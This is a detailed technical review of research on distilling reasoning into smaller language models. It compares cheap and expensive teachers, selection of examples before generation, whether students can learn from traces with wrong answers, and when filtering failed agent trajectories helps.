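*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* tests this with two Qwen2.5 teachers, with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, and students with 0.5 to 7 billion. In one task, Dyck Languages, a model has to complete a sequence of brackets. The smaller teacher solved 49 of the training problems and the larger one 90, and their students' accuracy differed by 18.5 points on average. When the researchers kept only the 44 problems that both teachers had solved, the difference fell to 3.25 points. On a word-sorting task, where the smaller teacher solved 76 problems and the larger one 101, the same restriction reduced the difference from 5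 points to 1.75.

Most of the stronger teacher's advantage on these two tasks thus seems to have come from having more correct examples, and little from better explanations. The evidence is limited because the teachers' datasets differed much in size only on these tasks, the datasets were tiny, and each test had about 100 questions. Keeping only the shared problems also removed the harder ones that only the stronger teacher could solve, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of the range of problems they covered.

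If the advantage is mostly quantity, a cheaper teacher could make up for it by writing more. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, made this comparison at equal compute. Generating one token takes roughly 2P arithmetic operations for a model with P parameters. If both teachers write solutions of similar length, the number of samples that each can afford is inversely proportional to its size:

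samples from cheap teacher = samples from expensive teacher × (P_expensive / P_cheap)

Gemma2-9B could therefore generate three solutions for every one by Gemma2-27B. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the team drew 30 solutions per problem from the small model and 10 from the large one, then removed those whose answers didn't match the answer key. The small model's data covered 6 percent more problems and had more than twice as many different correct solutions per problem. But more of its solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which checking the answers couldn't detect.

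A 7-billion-parameter student did 5.8 percent better, in relative terms, when trained on the small model's data than on the larger model's. Even Gemma2-27B improved more by training on the small model's solutions than on its own. The larger model's data was better when both models generated the same number of solutions. Most earlier comparisons had also used equal numbers of solutions, which may be why developers preferred strong teachers.

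A price-matched comparison gave larger gains. Gemini 1.5 Flash cost a thirty-fifth as much per token as Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the same budget covered 35 Flash solutions for every Pro solution. Students trained on the Flash data scored 11 to 32 percent higher, in relative terms, than those trained on the Pro data. Training on five Flash solutions per problem also beat training on one Pro solution, at about a seventh of the price. But sampling only one solution per problem is a poor way to use an expensive teacher, and many projects can afford more. OpenThoughts, for example, sampled 16 answers per question. With the Gemma models, the smaller teacher's lead in coverage shrank from 11 percent when the larger one generated one solution per problem to 6 percent when it generated ten.

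The strategy also depends on the filter, and generating more samples from a weak teacher works best when an exact check can remove its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment without the answer key, using either no filter or a language model as the judge. In both cases, the larger Gemma teacher's data was now slightly better than the smaller one's. More than 65 percent of the unfiltered Gemma solutions were wrong, as were about 25 percent of those the judge kept. Flash's data was still better than Pro's, but with no filter, two of the three students did better with 5 Flash solutions per problem than with 35.

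Later work qualifies the result further. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) also finds that weaker teachers give better value for money, but that whether the teacher reasons step by step matters more than its size or accuracy. Students learned more from small reasoning models than from larger models that did not reason. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), two teachers of the same size, one of them a reasoning model, wrote article summaries to train students with under a billion parameters. The reasoning teacher's summaries scored 88.6 on a checklist and the other teacher's scored 68.8. Most of this gap remained between their students, who scored 75.1 and 56.9. The weaker teacher's student did no better than a model with no distillation. Summaries have no answer key, so a developer can't easily turn a larger number of mediocre ones into a set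 of good ones.

### Choosing before generating

With all of these methods, the developer pays for outputs that are then thrown away. The developer could save that money by predicting which examples will be useful before the teacher generates them.

*From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SFTProbe. The teacher first writes only the first 100 tokens of each solution, in which it usually restates the problem. The researchers slightly change the student's parameters and measure the altered student's loss, or how badly it predicts these tokens. Problems with a high loss tend to be harder, so the method drops those with a low loss. The teacher then writes 1,000 tokens for each remaining problem, and the researchers measure the loss on these under several different alterations. Training on examples with similar patterns of losses would change the student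 in similar ways, so the method groups these examples and takes an equal number from each group. Finally, the teacher writes full solutions for only the selected problems.

A student trained on 5,000 mathematics examples chosen this way matched one trained on the 89,000 in OpenThoughts-Math, and the whole process took 53 times less computation. With 7,500 examples, the student scored 2.5 points higher. The two datasets came from different teachers, which may explain part of the result.

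SFTProbe selects for difficulty and variety, and it can't predict whether a solution will be correct. A developer who needs correct solutions would still have to check the finished ones, though far fewer of them. Prediction can also lose information. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive and Efficient Distillation for Lightweight Sentiment Analysis Models*, trained a small model to estimate how hard each prompt would be for the student before the teacher answered it. This reduced generation, but the students were worse than when the team filtered after the teacher had answered.

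## Do small models need correct reasoning to learn from?

The calculations so far treated wrong outputs as misleading, as noise or as having no effect. Experiments on reasoning traces suggest that a trace with a wrong final answer can instead teach a small model almost as much as one with a right answer. If so, a filter that removes such traces discards useful data.

### Filtering compared with random selection

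In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which steps in building a reasoning dataset matter. They changed one step at a time, usually training the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 31,600 examples and averaging its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, except in experiments that varied the teacher.

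The experiment on answer filters started with 63,200 answers written by the teacher. Each filter's dataset contained 31,600 of the answers that passed it, and the control was a random half of the 63,200, so all the datasets were the same size. The results are for mathematics questions.

| Answers kept | Examples | All eight tests | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
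| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Answers in English | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.1 |
| Answers a GPT model judged correct | 31,600 | 40.0 | 61.4 |
| Answers without long paragraphs | 31,600 | 38.0 | 64.5 |

Verification by a language model did worse than picking answers at random. The 1.6-point gap is about two and a half standard errors, but those errors only reflect variation across repeated tests of one trained student. A second training run might have given a smaller gap, or none.

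For code questions, the best filter was a small text classifier that selected answers resembling DeepSeek-R1's over those resembling GPT-4o-mini's. For science questions, the best filter kept the longest answers. Neither filter checks whether an answer is correct, and neither was clearly better than keeping every answer. The final recipe, which produced a dataset of 1.2 million examples, did not filter answers.

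The random control doesn't match the verified set on question difficulty, though. A verifier passes more answers to easy questions than to hard ones, so the verified set probably contained fewer hard questions than the random one. Some of the 1.6-point difference may come from losing those questions rather than from a benefit of wrong answers, but a developer who filters loses the points either way.

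Doubling the dataset added only 0.3 points. The choice of questions and teacher mattered much more. The best and worst sources of code questions differed by 17.2 points, and replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B as the mathematics teacher added 2.6 points, even though QwQ-32B itself scores lower on several of the tests.

Guha and colleagues also varied how many answers the teacher wrote per question while keeping the dataset at 31,600 examples. At 16 answers per question, the dataset covered only about 2,000 questions. On science questions without duplicates, a student trained on this dataset scored 36.2, compared with 35.0 for a student trained on one answer to each of 31,600 questions. In mathematics, four answers per question did best and 16 came second. By contrast, Lee and Liang had found that keeping every accepted solution made their model worse. One likely reason is that their filter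 let through many solutions to easy questions and few to hard ones, while Guha and colleagues used the same number of answers for every question.

### Unit tests, proofs and the size of the student

In the code experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote a unit test for each answer that contained Python. A student trained on 16,000 examples that passed scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while one trained on 16,000 random examples scored 38.5. The student trained on random examples also scored higher on two other coding benchmarks, by 1.3 and 3.1 points. But GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model than the teacher whose code it was testing, and its tests may often have been wrong or trivial, so the results are better evidence against filtering with a weaker model's tests than against training on correct code.

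Other experiments used OpenThoughts-114K, an earlier dataset that the team had verified partly with a language model. Filtering it with Math-Verify, a rule-based answer checker, left 83,000 examples. When the student was trained on this smaller set, its score fell from 89.0 to 82.2 on MATH-500 and from 44.0 to 22.7 on the 2025 AIME. The AIME drop is large for a loss of about a quarter of the data, even allowing for the noise in a 30-question test.

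Part of the explanation may be that a rule-based checker selects for answer format. When a different program parsed the students' answers, the student trained on the smaller set dropped to 55.0 on MATH-500, while the other still scored 84.4. The first student had apparently learned to write answers in a format that only some programs can parse.

Removing proof questions, which an answer checker can't grade, lowered the average score from 41.9 to 39.4. The paper's text gives the drop as 5.6 points, which doesn't match the scores in its table. Most of the drop was in code, and the science score went up, so it isn't clear that removing the proofs caused the drop.

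Guha and colleagues trained two students on OpenThoughts-114K and two on an unverified version of the same dataset.

| Student | Unverified data | Verified data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 45.0 | 41.9 |
| 32 billion parameters | 62.1 | 64.5 |

Verification hurt the small student and helped the large one in mathematics, code and science. The paper doesn't state the size of the unverified dataset, but it was presumably larger than the verified one, since verification can only remove examples. The small student may therefore have done better on the unverified data because there was more of it, rather than because it contained wrong answers.

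That objection doesn't work for the large student. It did better when trained on the verified set, even though that set was probably smaller, so correct data seems to have helped. Perhaps a larger model can already reason in steps and learns more from the details, where the errors are. This is only a guess, because each cell of the table comes from a single trained model.

### Training only on wrong answers

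A more direct test is to train one student on correct traces and another on incorrect ones. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,000 mathematics problems. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, wrote 16 traces for each problem, and Math-Verify sorted them into 22,222 with correct final answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones. The table shows the students' average accuracy on five mathematics tests. The last column is the improvement from incorrect traces as a share of the improvement from correct ones.

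| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 79% |

The team also trained every student with a second loss function. Across all runs, students trained only on incorrect traces reached 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained only on correct ones.

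The result held when Yu and colleagues changed the set-up. On tests of science, general knowledge and code, students trained on correct traces and those trained on incorrect ones differed by about a point on average. The gaps on the mathematics tests were under a point when the students trained on science questions instead of mathematics, and also when the teacher came from another model family (Gemma3-12B). The largest gap in these extra tests came from long traces that the teacher wrote in its "thinking" mode. The 4-billion-parameter student scored 46.5 after training on the correct ones and 44.4 after training on the incorrect ones.

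The comparison favours the incorrect traces in some ways. There were 16 percent more of them, and they came disproportionately from hard problems, which may be more useful to practise on. Some were probably correct, too. If Math-Verify rejected right answers at the same rate as the checkers Huang and colleagues tested (14 percent on average), about 3,600 of the "incorrect" traces had the right answer. Without these advantages, the comparison might have shown a somewhat larger benefit from correctness, but they seem unlikely to account for nearly all of the gain.

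Yu and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect traces. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 512 correct traces scored 20.4. Adding five incorrect traces for each correct one raised the score to 26.4. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

None of the earlier assumptions about incorrect traces predicts this gain. If they misled the student, it would have learned the opposite of the truth from a set with five incorrect traces for every correct one. If they only added noise, the mixed set of 3,072 traces would have been worth 3,072 × (1/6)², or about 85 correct ones, far fewer than the original 512. If they had no effect, the score would have stayed the same. The incorrect traces must have helped somewhat, although the student trained on the larger set also trained for six times as many steps, which may explain part of the gain.

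*In Good GRACEs* offers some further support. Its students, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, trained on 16 responses per problem from each of 15 teachers, including any incorrect ones. The paper reports that filtering the responses for correctness didn't significantly affect its results.

### Wrong answers against human solutions

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) added a comparison with solutions written by people. Their teacher model, Gemma-2-27B, wrote 64 solutions to each problem. The researchers picked one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer where both existed. They then trained students on the right-answer set, the wrong-answer set and the human solutions. The table gives the results, in percent, for Gemma-2-2B, a student with 2 billion parameters. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

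| Task | Human solutions | Teacher, wrong answers | Teacher, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MBPP | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | none available | 16 | 36 |

On the three tasks with human solutions, students scored higher when trained on the teacher's wrong solutions than on carefully checked human ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on GSM8K, scoring 59 percent with the teacher's wrong solutions and 39 percent with human ones. Each score is the student's best on the test at any point in training, so all of them somewhat overstate performance. The GSM8K training sets also had only 594 examples each, because the teacher rarely got those problems wrong.

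Right answers were still better than wrong ones on MATH, MBPP and especially Countdown, a puzzle where three or four given numbers must be combined to reach a target. The gap on MATH, 4 points out of 23, is much larger than most of those Yu and colleagues found.

### Most steps in a failed trace are sound

One explanation for these results is that a trace with a wrong answer is mostly right. Yu and colleagues give the example of multiplying a long chain of fractions, 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. Each fraction simplifies to the form (n + 1)/n, so nearly everything cancels, leaving 502. In one failed attempt, the teacher found the pattern, wrote out the product and cancelled the terms correctly, but started counting from 2 instead of 1 and got 503/2. A student that imitates this trace learns a good method along with one counting error.

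A calculation shows how common such traces could be. Suppose a solution has 40 steps, the teacher gets each one right 98 percent of the time, and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong. Only 45 percent of solutions will have the right answer, close to the 46 percent in the Yu experiment. But the failed solutions will contain an average of 1.4 mistakes, so over 96 percent of their steps will be right. Even if everything after the first mistake were useless, the steps before it would make up an average of 42 percent of a failed solution.

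Supervised fine-tuning gives every output token equal weight, and the final answer takes up only a few of the 1,337 tokens in an average trace from the Yu experiment. The theory of wrong labels assumes that the student learns only from the label, which is why a rule such as n(1 − 2e)² predicts much more harm from wrong labels. For reasoning traces, e would have to be the share of wrong steps rather than wrong answers.

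If this explanation is right, training on traces with mostly bad steps should do harm. Chandra and colleagues tested this by asking the teacher for completely flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixing them with correct ones. Gemma-2-2B solved 12 percent of MATH problems before training and 23 percent after training on correct solutions only. The score after training fell to 18 percent when a quarter of the solutions were flawed, 14 percent when half were, 12 percent when three quarters were and 8 percent when all were.

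Bad reasoning hurts, and training on nothing else is worse than not training at all. Training on the teacher's ordinary failures gave a score of 19 percent, about the same as training on a mix of one invented solution to every three correct ones. When Chandra and colleagues read ten of these failures, they found only minor problems in six. Some solutions with right answers had serious flaws.

### Do students learn only the form?

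Yu and colleagues prefer another explanation, which they call the behavioural hypothesis. They argue that the student already has most of the knowledge it needs, and that training teaches it to use this knowledge in long, orderly solutions. If so, the correctness of the solutions and the choice of problems would matter little.

They support this with three further experiments:

- A 4-billion-parameter student solved 13.1 percent of the 3,000 training problems before training. After training on wrong answers to these very problems, it solved 34.6 percent, almost as many as the student trained on right answers (36.4 percent). It had not memorised the wrong answers.
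- Two larger students, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained only on problems that they could already solve at least seven times out of eight. They improved about as much as students trained on the 3,000 random problems.
- When the team drew the same number of traces from 500 problems or from 16,000, keeping only correct ones, the students scored about the same.

The last result goes against the earlier estimate that many solutions to one problem are worth only about two independent ones. Such solutions may well repeat the same facts, but a student model can apparently still learn how to reason from them.

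The strongest support may come from scores that the paper reports but doesn't interpret this way. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter student was right in 19.1 percent of its attempts at the five mathematics tests, but it solved 62.8 percent of the problems at least once in 16 tries. Training on correct traces raised the share of correct attempts to 42.8 percent, but the share of problems solved at least once rose only to 69.6 percent. Training on incorrect traces gave almost identical results, 43.2 and 69.5 percent. Most of the improvement thus came from solving problems more reliably, and comparatively little came from solving problems the student couldn't solve before.

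Guha and colleagues tested the form of the traces more directly. They removed the passages in which the teacher reconsiders its work, which begin with words such as "wait", from 12,000 examples. The student's average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3. But this also cut the average trace from about 11,600 tokens to 328, removing nearly all of the worked mathematics. The experiment shows that long traces are valuable, but not whether this is because of their form or their content.

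The form of reasoning can't be enough on its own, because students trained on completely flawed solutions got worse, even though those solutions presumably looked like reasoning too. The two explanations are compatible if the student needs examples of orderly reasoning in which most steps are valid, but can tolerate occasional errors.

### Closeness to the student's own writing

Neither explanation accounts for why training on the teacher's wrong solutions works better than training on correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues suggest that text written by a language model is closer to what the student would write, and so easier to learn from. Before training, Gemma-2-2B predicted the human solutions to MATH problems less well (a loss of 0.86) than the teacher's right and wrong ones (0.57 and 0.58).

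To test this, the researchers had the teacher rewrite the human solutions in its own words without adding anything. The 2-billion-parameter student's score on MATH rose from 17 to 20 percent. A 9-billion-parameter student's score rose from 30 to 37 percent, above the 34 percent it reached with the teacher's own correct solutions. On MBPP, rewriting raised all three students' scores by 5 to 18 points.

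This is good evidence that wording matters, but less clear evidence that closeness is the reason. The rewritten solutions were hardly more predictable to the student. Their perplexity, a measure based on the loss, fell only 3 percent, from 3.996 to 3.873. The teacher may also have made the solutions clearer, despite its instructions.

Other results count against closeness as the main factor. The completely flawed solutions had a starting loss of 0.59, nearly the same as the correct ones, but training on them led to a score of 8 percent instead of 23. *In Good GRACEs* found that the student's performance after training had a correlation of only 0.44 with its loss on the teacher's text beforehand. The teacher's accuracy had an even weaker correlation, at 0.11. The paper's GRACE score had a correlation of up to 0.86. The score is lower (better) when the text calls for small changes to the student's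 parameters and when those changes are spread over many directions. These results suggest that both closeness and variety help.

When one of the students in that paper served as its own teacher, the training text was as close as possible to its own writing, but the student reached only 4 percent accuracy.

### Familiar traces or unfamiliar ones

When a problem has several correct traces, a developer must choose which to use. Two approaches from 2026 seem to conflict, since one selects traces to which the student model assigns high probability and the other selects material that the student can't yet handle.

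*Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and Shen, 2026) takes the first approach. The student tries each problem five times, and problems it always solves are dropped. A teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, then sees one of the student's failed attempts and writes five corrections, usually keeping the part before the first mistake. The teacher's prompt depends on how the student fails. If the student keeps giving the same wrong answer, the teacher addresses that error in several different ways, and if the wrong answers vary, the teacher supplies a complete method.

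After discarding corrections with wrong answers, the method picks the one with the highest score:

score = average of log P_student(token | problem, text so far)

The average covers only the first eight sentences after the student's mistake. Once the student is back on track, it should find the rest easy whichever correction it follows, so later tokens would be weak evidence of which correction it could have produced.

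Zhu and colleagues compared this rule with choosing a correct trace at random from the same candidates. The rule raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 76.6 to 79.0 for a Llama-3.1-8B student and from 79.0 to 80.0 for a DeepSeek-Math-7B student. Scoring the whole correction instead of its first eight sentences gave the Llama student 77.3, barely above random choice. But they seem to have compared window lengths on the same five tests, which may exaggerate the advantage of eight sentences. Tailoring the prompts mattered more than the selection rule, since using one prompt for every kind of failure lowered the score to 72.9.

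*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Sina Weibo trained using the second approach. The developers first removed traces with wrong answers, failed code or evidently invalid steps, and trained on the rest. For a second round, they kept only traces of at least 5,000 tokens, on problems that an earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong at least 75 percent of the time. A small model rarely writes correct solutions of this kind. SFTProbe, described earlier, similarly drops problems whose solutions the student already predicts well.

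After further training with reinforcement learning, VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3 percent on the 2026 AIME, in the range of models over a hundred times larger. Strict filtering for correctness is therefore compatible with an excellent small model. But Xu and colleagues used a long series of training stages and don't report a version without the filter or the focus on hard problems, so whether either was responsible for the score can't be determined from their results.

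The two approaches are mostly compatible. Xu and colleagues choose among problems, while Zhu and colleagues drop problems the student has mastered and then choose mostly among solutions to the same problem. A developer could combine them by picking problems the student usually fails and, for each, the correct solution it can most easily continue. The approaches conflict only over which of several correct solutions to a hard problem to use. The comparison with random selection supports using the more familiar solution, at least when the student needs help getting past a specific mistake.

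### Where correctness matters more

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, and from student models that had probably already been trained on a lot of it. Such a student doesn't need the new data to teach it the mathematics. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the students Chandra and colleagues used, solved 53 percent of MATH problems before any training on their data, and gained little from any of the datasets.

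Results differ for less prepared students. None of the models that Chandra and colleagues tested could solve Countdown puzzles without examples in the prompt. After training on wrong answers, they solved 16 to 21 percent, compared with 34 to 38 percent after training on right answers. The wrong answers followed the rules of the puzzle and only missed the target, so they had the correct form but contained no successful search. In the Yu experiment, Llama-3.1-8B lost the most from incorrect traces. It was the only student from outside the teacher's model family, Qwen. Either its weaker preparation in mathematics or its distance from the teacher could explain why it lost the most.

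The kind of mistake also matters. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their teacher was competent and that many of its failures were nearly correct. A worse teacher, or much harder problems, would produce more traces like the invented ones that did so much damage. A developer can roughly estimate the mix by reading a few dozen rejected traces and counting how many go wrong in one place and how many make no sense from the start. In tasks where a model acts over many steps, such as fixing software, failed attempts may contain far less worth copying, and removing them often does help.

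## When does removing failed outputs clearly help?

The best evidence for removing failures comes from agents, which are models that work on a task by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. A program can often check the final result of an attempt, for example by running tests on the final code. But the full record of an attempt, called a trajectory, may contain dozens of commands, and a student trained on a failed trajectory learns to reproduce all of them, including the ones that caused the failure.

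### Two experiments on terminal tasks

*CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of practice tasks for the Linux command line, such as debugging programs and administering servers. Language models wrote the tasks, their tests and a private hint for each task. The team kept a task only if an agent solved it with the hint and failed without it, which removed the easy ones. The teacher was Kimi-K2.6 and the student was Qwen3-32B.

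Before training, the student solved 3.4 percent of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks. It solved 28.2 percent after training on all 10,000 of the teacher's trajectories, and 33.4 percent after training on only the 6,000 that passed every test. The 4,000 failures seem to have done harm, because the two trained students should have scored about the same if the failures had only been useless.

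Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison at two levels of difficulty in *Terminal-Universe*. They used trajectories from public datasets to rebuild the files the agents had worked on, then had a model invent new tasks for these projects. The simpler tasks involved one project. In the harder ones, the agent had to study a second project and reproduce one of its features in the first. The teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, solved 72.3 percent of the simpler tasks and 49.2 percent of the harder ones on its first try. Before training, the student, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 46.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the test.

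The table gives the students' scores in percent, with the number of training trajectories in brackets.

| Training tasks | All trajectories | Successful ones only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLI-Universe | 28.2 (10,000) | 33.4 (6,000) | +5.2 |
| Terminal-Universe, simpler | 56.0 ± 3.3 (35,100) | 56.4 ± 2.6 (25,400) | +0.4 |
| Terminal-Universe, harder | 53.2 ± 2.1 (7,100) | 55.4 ± 2.7 (3,500) | +2.2 |

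The 0.4-point difference is far smaller than the margins. The 2.2-point difference is about the size of a single margin, so the two ranges overlap. If the margins are standard deviations over the six test runs of each student, 2.2 points is about 1.6 standard errors, which is only suggestive evidence of a real difference.

The 5.2-point difference for CLI-Universe is the only one larger than every margin in the table, but that comparison has no margins itself. Each score averages four attempts per task. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.5 points. That probably overstates the noise, because a student model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. But the estimate also leaves out variation between training runs, which would increase it.

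Wu and colleagues conclude that filtering matters more for harder tasks. The filter gained 1.8 points more on those tasks than on simpler ones, but that difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points. A safer conclusion is that the filter removed half of the harder data without any visible loss in performance.

The simpler tasks also allow a rough correction for dataset size. A student trained on half of the unfiltered data, 17,600 trajectories, scored 53.2, and one trained on all of it scored 56.0. By interpolation, a student trained on a random 25,400 trajectories would have scored about 54.7, which is 1.7 points below the score from the filtered set of the same size. Successful trajectories may therefore have been slightly more useful than average. Adding the failed trajectories to them gave no benefit but did no visible harm.

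### Failures under close supervision

The same kind of filter made almost no difference in an experiment in *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The student, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each task itself. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed every step before it ran and either approved it or replaced it with a corrected one. The reviewer had notes on good procedure and common mistakes, but not the answers. The student then trained on the corrected trajectories and took the test without a reviewer.

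On a test of 100 spreadsheet tasks, the student scored 31 percent before training, 43 percent after training on all 691 trajectories and 44 percent after training on a filtered set of 487. The last two scores differ by one task. Repeating the filtered training with two other random seeds gave scores of 43 and 49 percent.

This was an undemanding test of filtering, since 81 percent of the attempts had succeeded. The filtered set also left out at least 73 successful trajectories.

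Failures were more common in a chemistry task, where the student had to work out which molecules react to form a given product. About 41 percent of the 500 trajectories ended in a wrong answer. Ye and colleagues trained on all 500, and report that this gave a better student than training on only the successes.

Giving the reviewer the correct answers raised the share of successful trajectories from 59.4 to 98.6 percent, but it lowered the student's score after training from 30 to 15 percent, barely above the 12 percent before training. The likely reason is that a reviewer who knows the answer can steer the student straight to it without showing how to find it. A filter that checks only the result would accept nearly all of these trajectories.

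GPT-5.6 Sol's own trajectories were no better as training data. On spreadsheets, a student trained on 487 of them scored 20 percent, well below the untrained model. That student repeated an identical command at least five times in 13 percent of its test attempts, which the student trained on reviewed trajectories never did. Ye and colleagues suggest that a strong model working alone rarely gets into the situations that a weak student's mistakes create, so its trajectories contain few examples of recovering from them.

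### Why TREK uses only verified outputs

*TREK* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for discarding failures. It prepares a student for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a problem many times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. If the student never solves a problem, there is nothing to reinforce, so TREK finds these problems and asks a teacher for solutions. It discards the solutions that fail the check. Much like the selection rule of Zhu and colleagues, it then ranks the rest by how easily the student could have written them, ignoring the most and least predictable tokens. The student trains briefly on the solutions it could most easily have written and then returns to reinforcement learning.

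With DeepSeek-V4 as the teacher, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score on the 2025 AIME from 36.9 percent with reinforcement learning alone to 40.3 percent. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, another student's success rate rose from 12.5 to 26.7 percent, averaged over ten training runs.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues exclude failed teacher outputs, although they accept that these can contain useful reasoning. They say that for students with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, such outputs are often too far from anything the student would write, which makes training unstable. They expect that larger students could learn from near misses. Their main experiments compare the whole method with ordinary reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much excluding failed outputs contributes.

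Distance from the student is also a doubtful reason to filter by correctness. In Chandra and colleagues' study, the teacher's wrong solutions were almost exactly as predictable to the small student as its right ones. TREK's problems are harder, so its failures may well be more distant. But TREK already ranks solutions by distance, and it could use that ranking to remove only the distant failures.

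A better reason to remove failed outputs may be that the next stage, reinforcement learning, requires the student to succeed sometimes. A student can learn to reason in an orderly way from failed solutions, but if it still never reaches a correct answer, there is no success to reinforce.

### When no program can check the result

For many tasks, the only available verifier is another model. In *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration*, Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate phone apps from screenshots. They had a model explore 20 apps and invent about 20,000 tasks, such as deleting certain calendar events. An agent built around GPT-4o attempted the tasks, and a judge model used the screenshots and actions to decide whether each attempt had succeeded.

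The team had two judges filter the same 20,000 attempts. GPT-4o accepted about 8,000, and a 7-billion-parameter student trained on these solved 40.1 percent of AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted about 12,000, and the resulting student solved 38.6 percent. The untrained model solved 19.5 percent. The stricter judge's data did at least as well with a third fewer examples, but the 1.5-point difference is small, since a similar measurement in the paper has a margin of 3.1 points. The team didn't train a student on all 20,000 attempts, so we can't tell whether either judge was better than no filter.

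For open-ended instructions, AlpaGasus provides better evidence despite its age, because training on its filtered data worked better than training on either a random selection or the full dataset. Its examples were ordinary questions and requests, so the result may not carry over to agents.

A judge can also look at how an agent worked instead of whether it succeeded. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compares the two approaches for agents whose task is to train other language models. Selecting trajectories by behaviour gave an overall score of 30.66, against 26.13 for selecting by outcome. The agent trained on outcome-filtered data improved 8 of the 12 test settings, against 7 for the other agent, but it never completed a successful training run in two settings, while the other agent completed at least one in every setting. These scores have no error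 margins either.

Repairing unsuitable outputs can work better than removing them. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a teacher that controlled a simulated robot sometimes relied on memories that the student would not have. Excluding those responses from training raised the student's success rate from 18.1 to 55.2 percent. Having a model rewrite them and keeping the versions a judge accepted raised it to 64.6 percent. Rewriting made the dataset about 50 percent larger than exclusion did, but at a similar number of training steps, rewriting still gave a higher success rate, 60.2 percent compared with 55.2. With 800 test episodes, that 5-point difference is about two standard errors.

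### What separates these results from the ones in mathematics?

In mathematics, student models learned nearly as much from wrong traces as from right ones, but training on failures did more harm in some of the agent experiments. At least five differences between the settings could explain this, and the strength of the evidence for them varies a lot.

**Task difficulty.** Terminal-Universe compares the effect of filtering on easier and harder tasks, using the same teacher and student for both, but the result is inconclusive. Because the harder tasks also had nearly twice the failure rate and much longer trajectories (a median of 23 turns instead of 14), even a clear result would not have shown that difficulty itself was responsible.

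**How far a failure spreads.** This is probably the most plausible explanation of the five.

The support comes mostly from comparisons between studies. In the earlier example of a 40-step mathematics solution, under 4 percent of the steps in a failed attempt were wrong. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that mistakes made up as much as 24 percent of the steps in failed coding trajectories, based on reading 20 by hand. An agent's mistakes also change its environment. A bad edit stays in the file, and the agent may spend the rest of the attempt reacting to it.

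Chandra and colleagues tested this directly in mathematics, where student models got steadily worse as the share of thoroughly flawed solutions rose. For agents, the closest to a direct test is the RSI-Dojo comparison, in which behaviour was a better guide than outcome. The Harness-Zero results are also consistent with this, because the reviewer had already corrected many of the bad steps in the failed trajectories. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* proposes a compromise for uncorrected failures, in which a critic model marks each step and the student trains only on the good ones.

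Only Guha and colleagues directly compared students of different sizes. Verification hurt their 7-billion-parameter student and helped their 32-billion-parameter one, with a single training run for each. The agent experiments follow the same order, with a gain at 32 billion parameters, an unclear result at 27 billion and almost no gain at 9 billion. But they also differ in their tasks, teachers and data, so this is weak support. *TREK* predicts that larger students will cope better with failures, which suggests that filtering would help them less. Training a small and a large agent on the same filtered and unfiltered trajectories would help to show whether student size matters.

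**Base error rate.** A filter can't help much if there is little to remove, and comparisons across studies give this some support. Failures made up 40 percent of the CLI-Universe data and about half of the harder Terminal-Universe data, but only 28 percent of the simpler data and at most 19 percent of the spreadsheet data, where filtering gained a point or less. A high error rate seems to matter only when the typical failure is harmful. In the chemistry task, 41 percent of trajectories failed, yet keeping them helped, and the student models that Yu and colleagues trained on mathematics learned well from traces that were all marked wrong.

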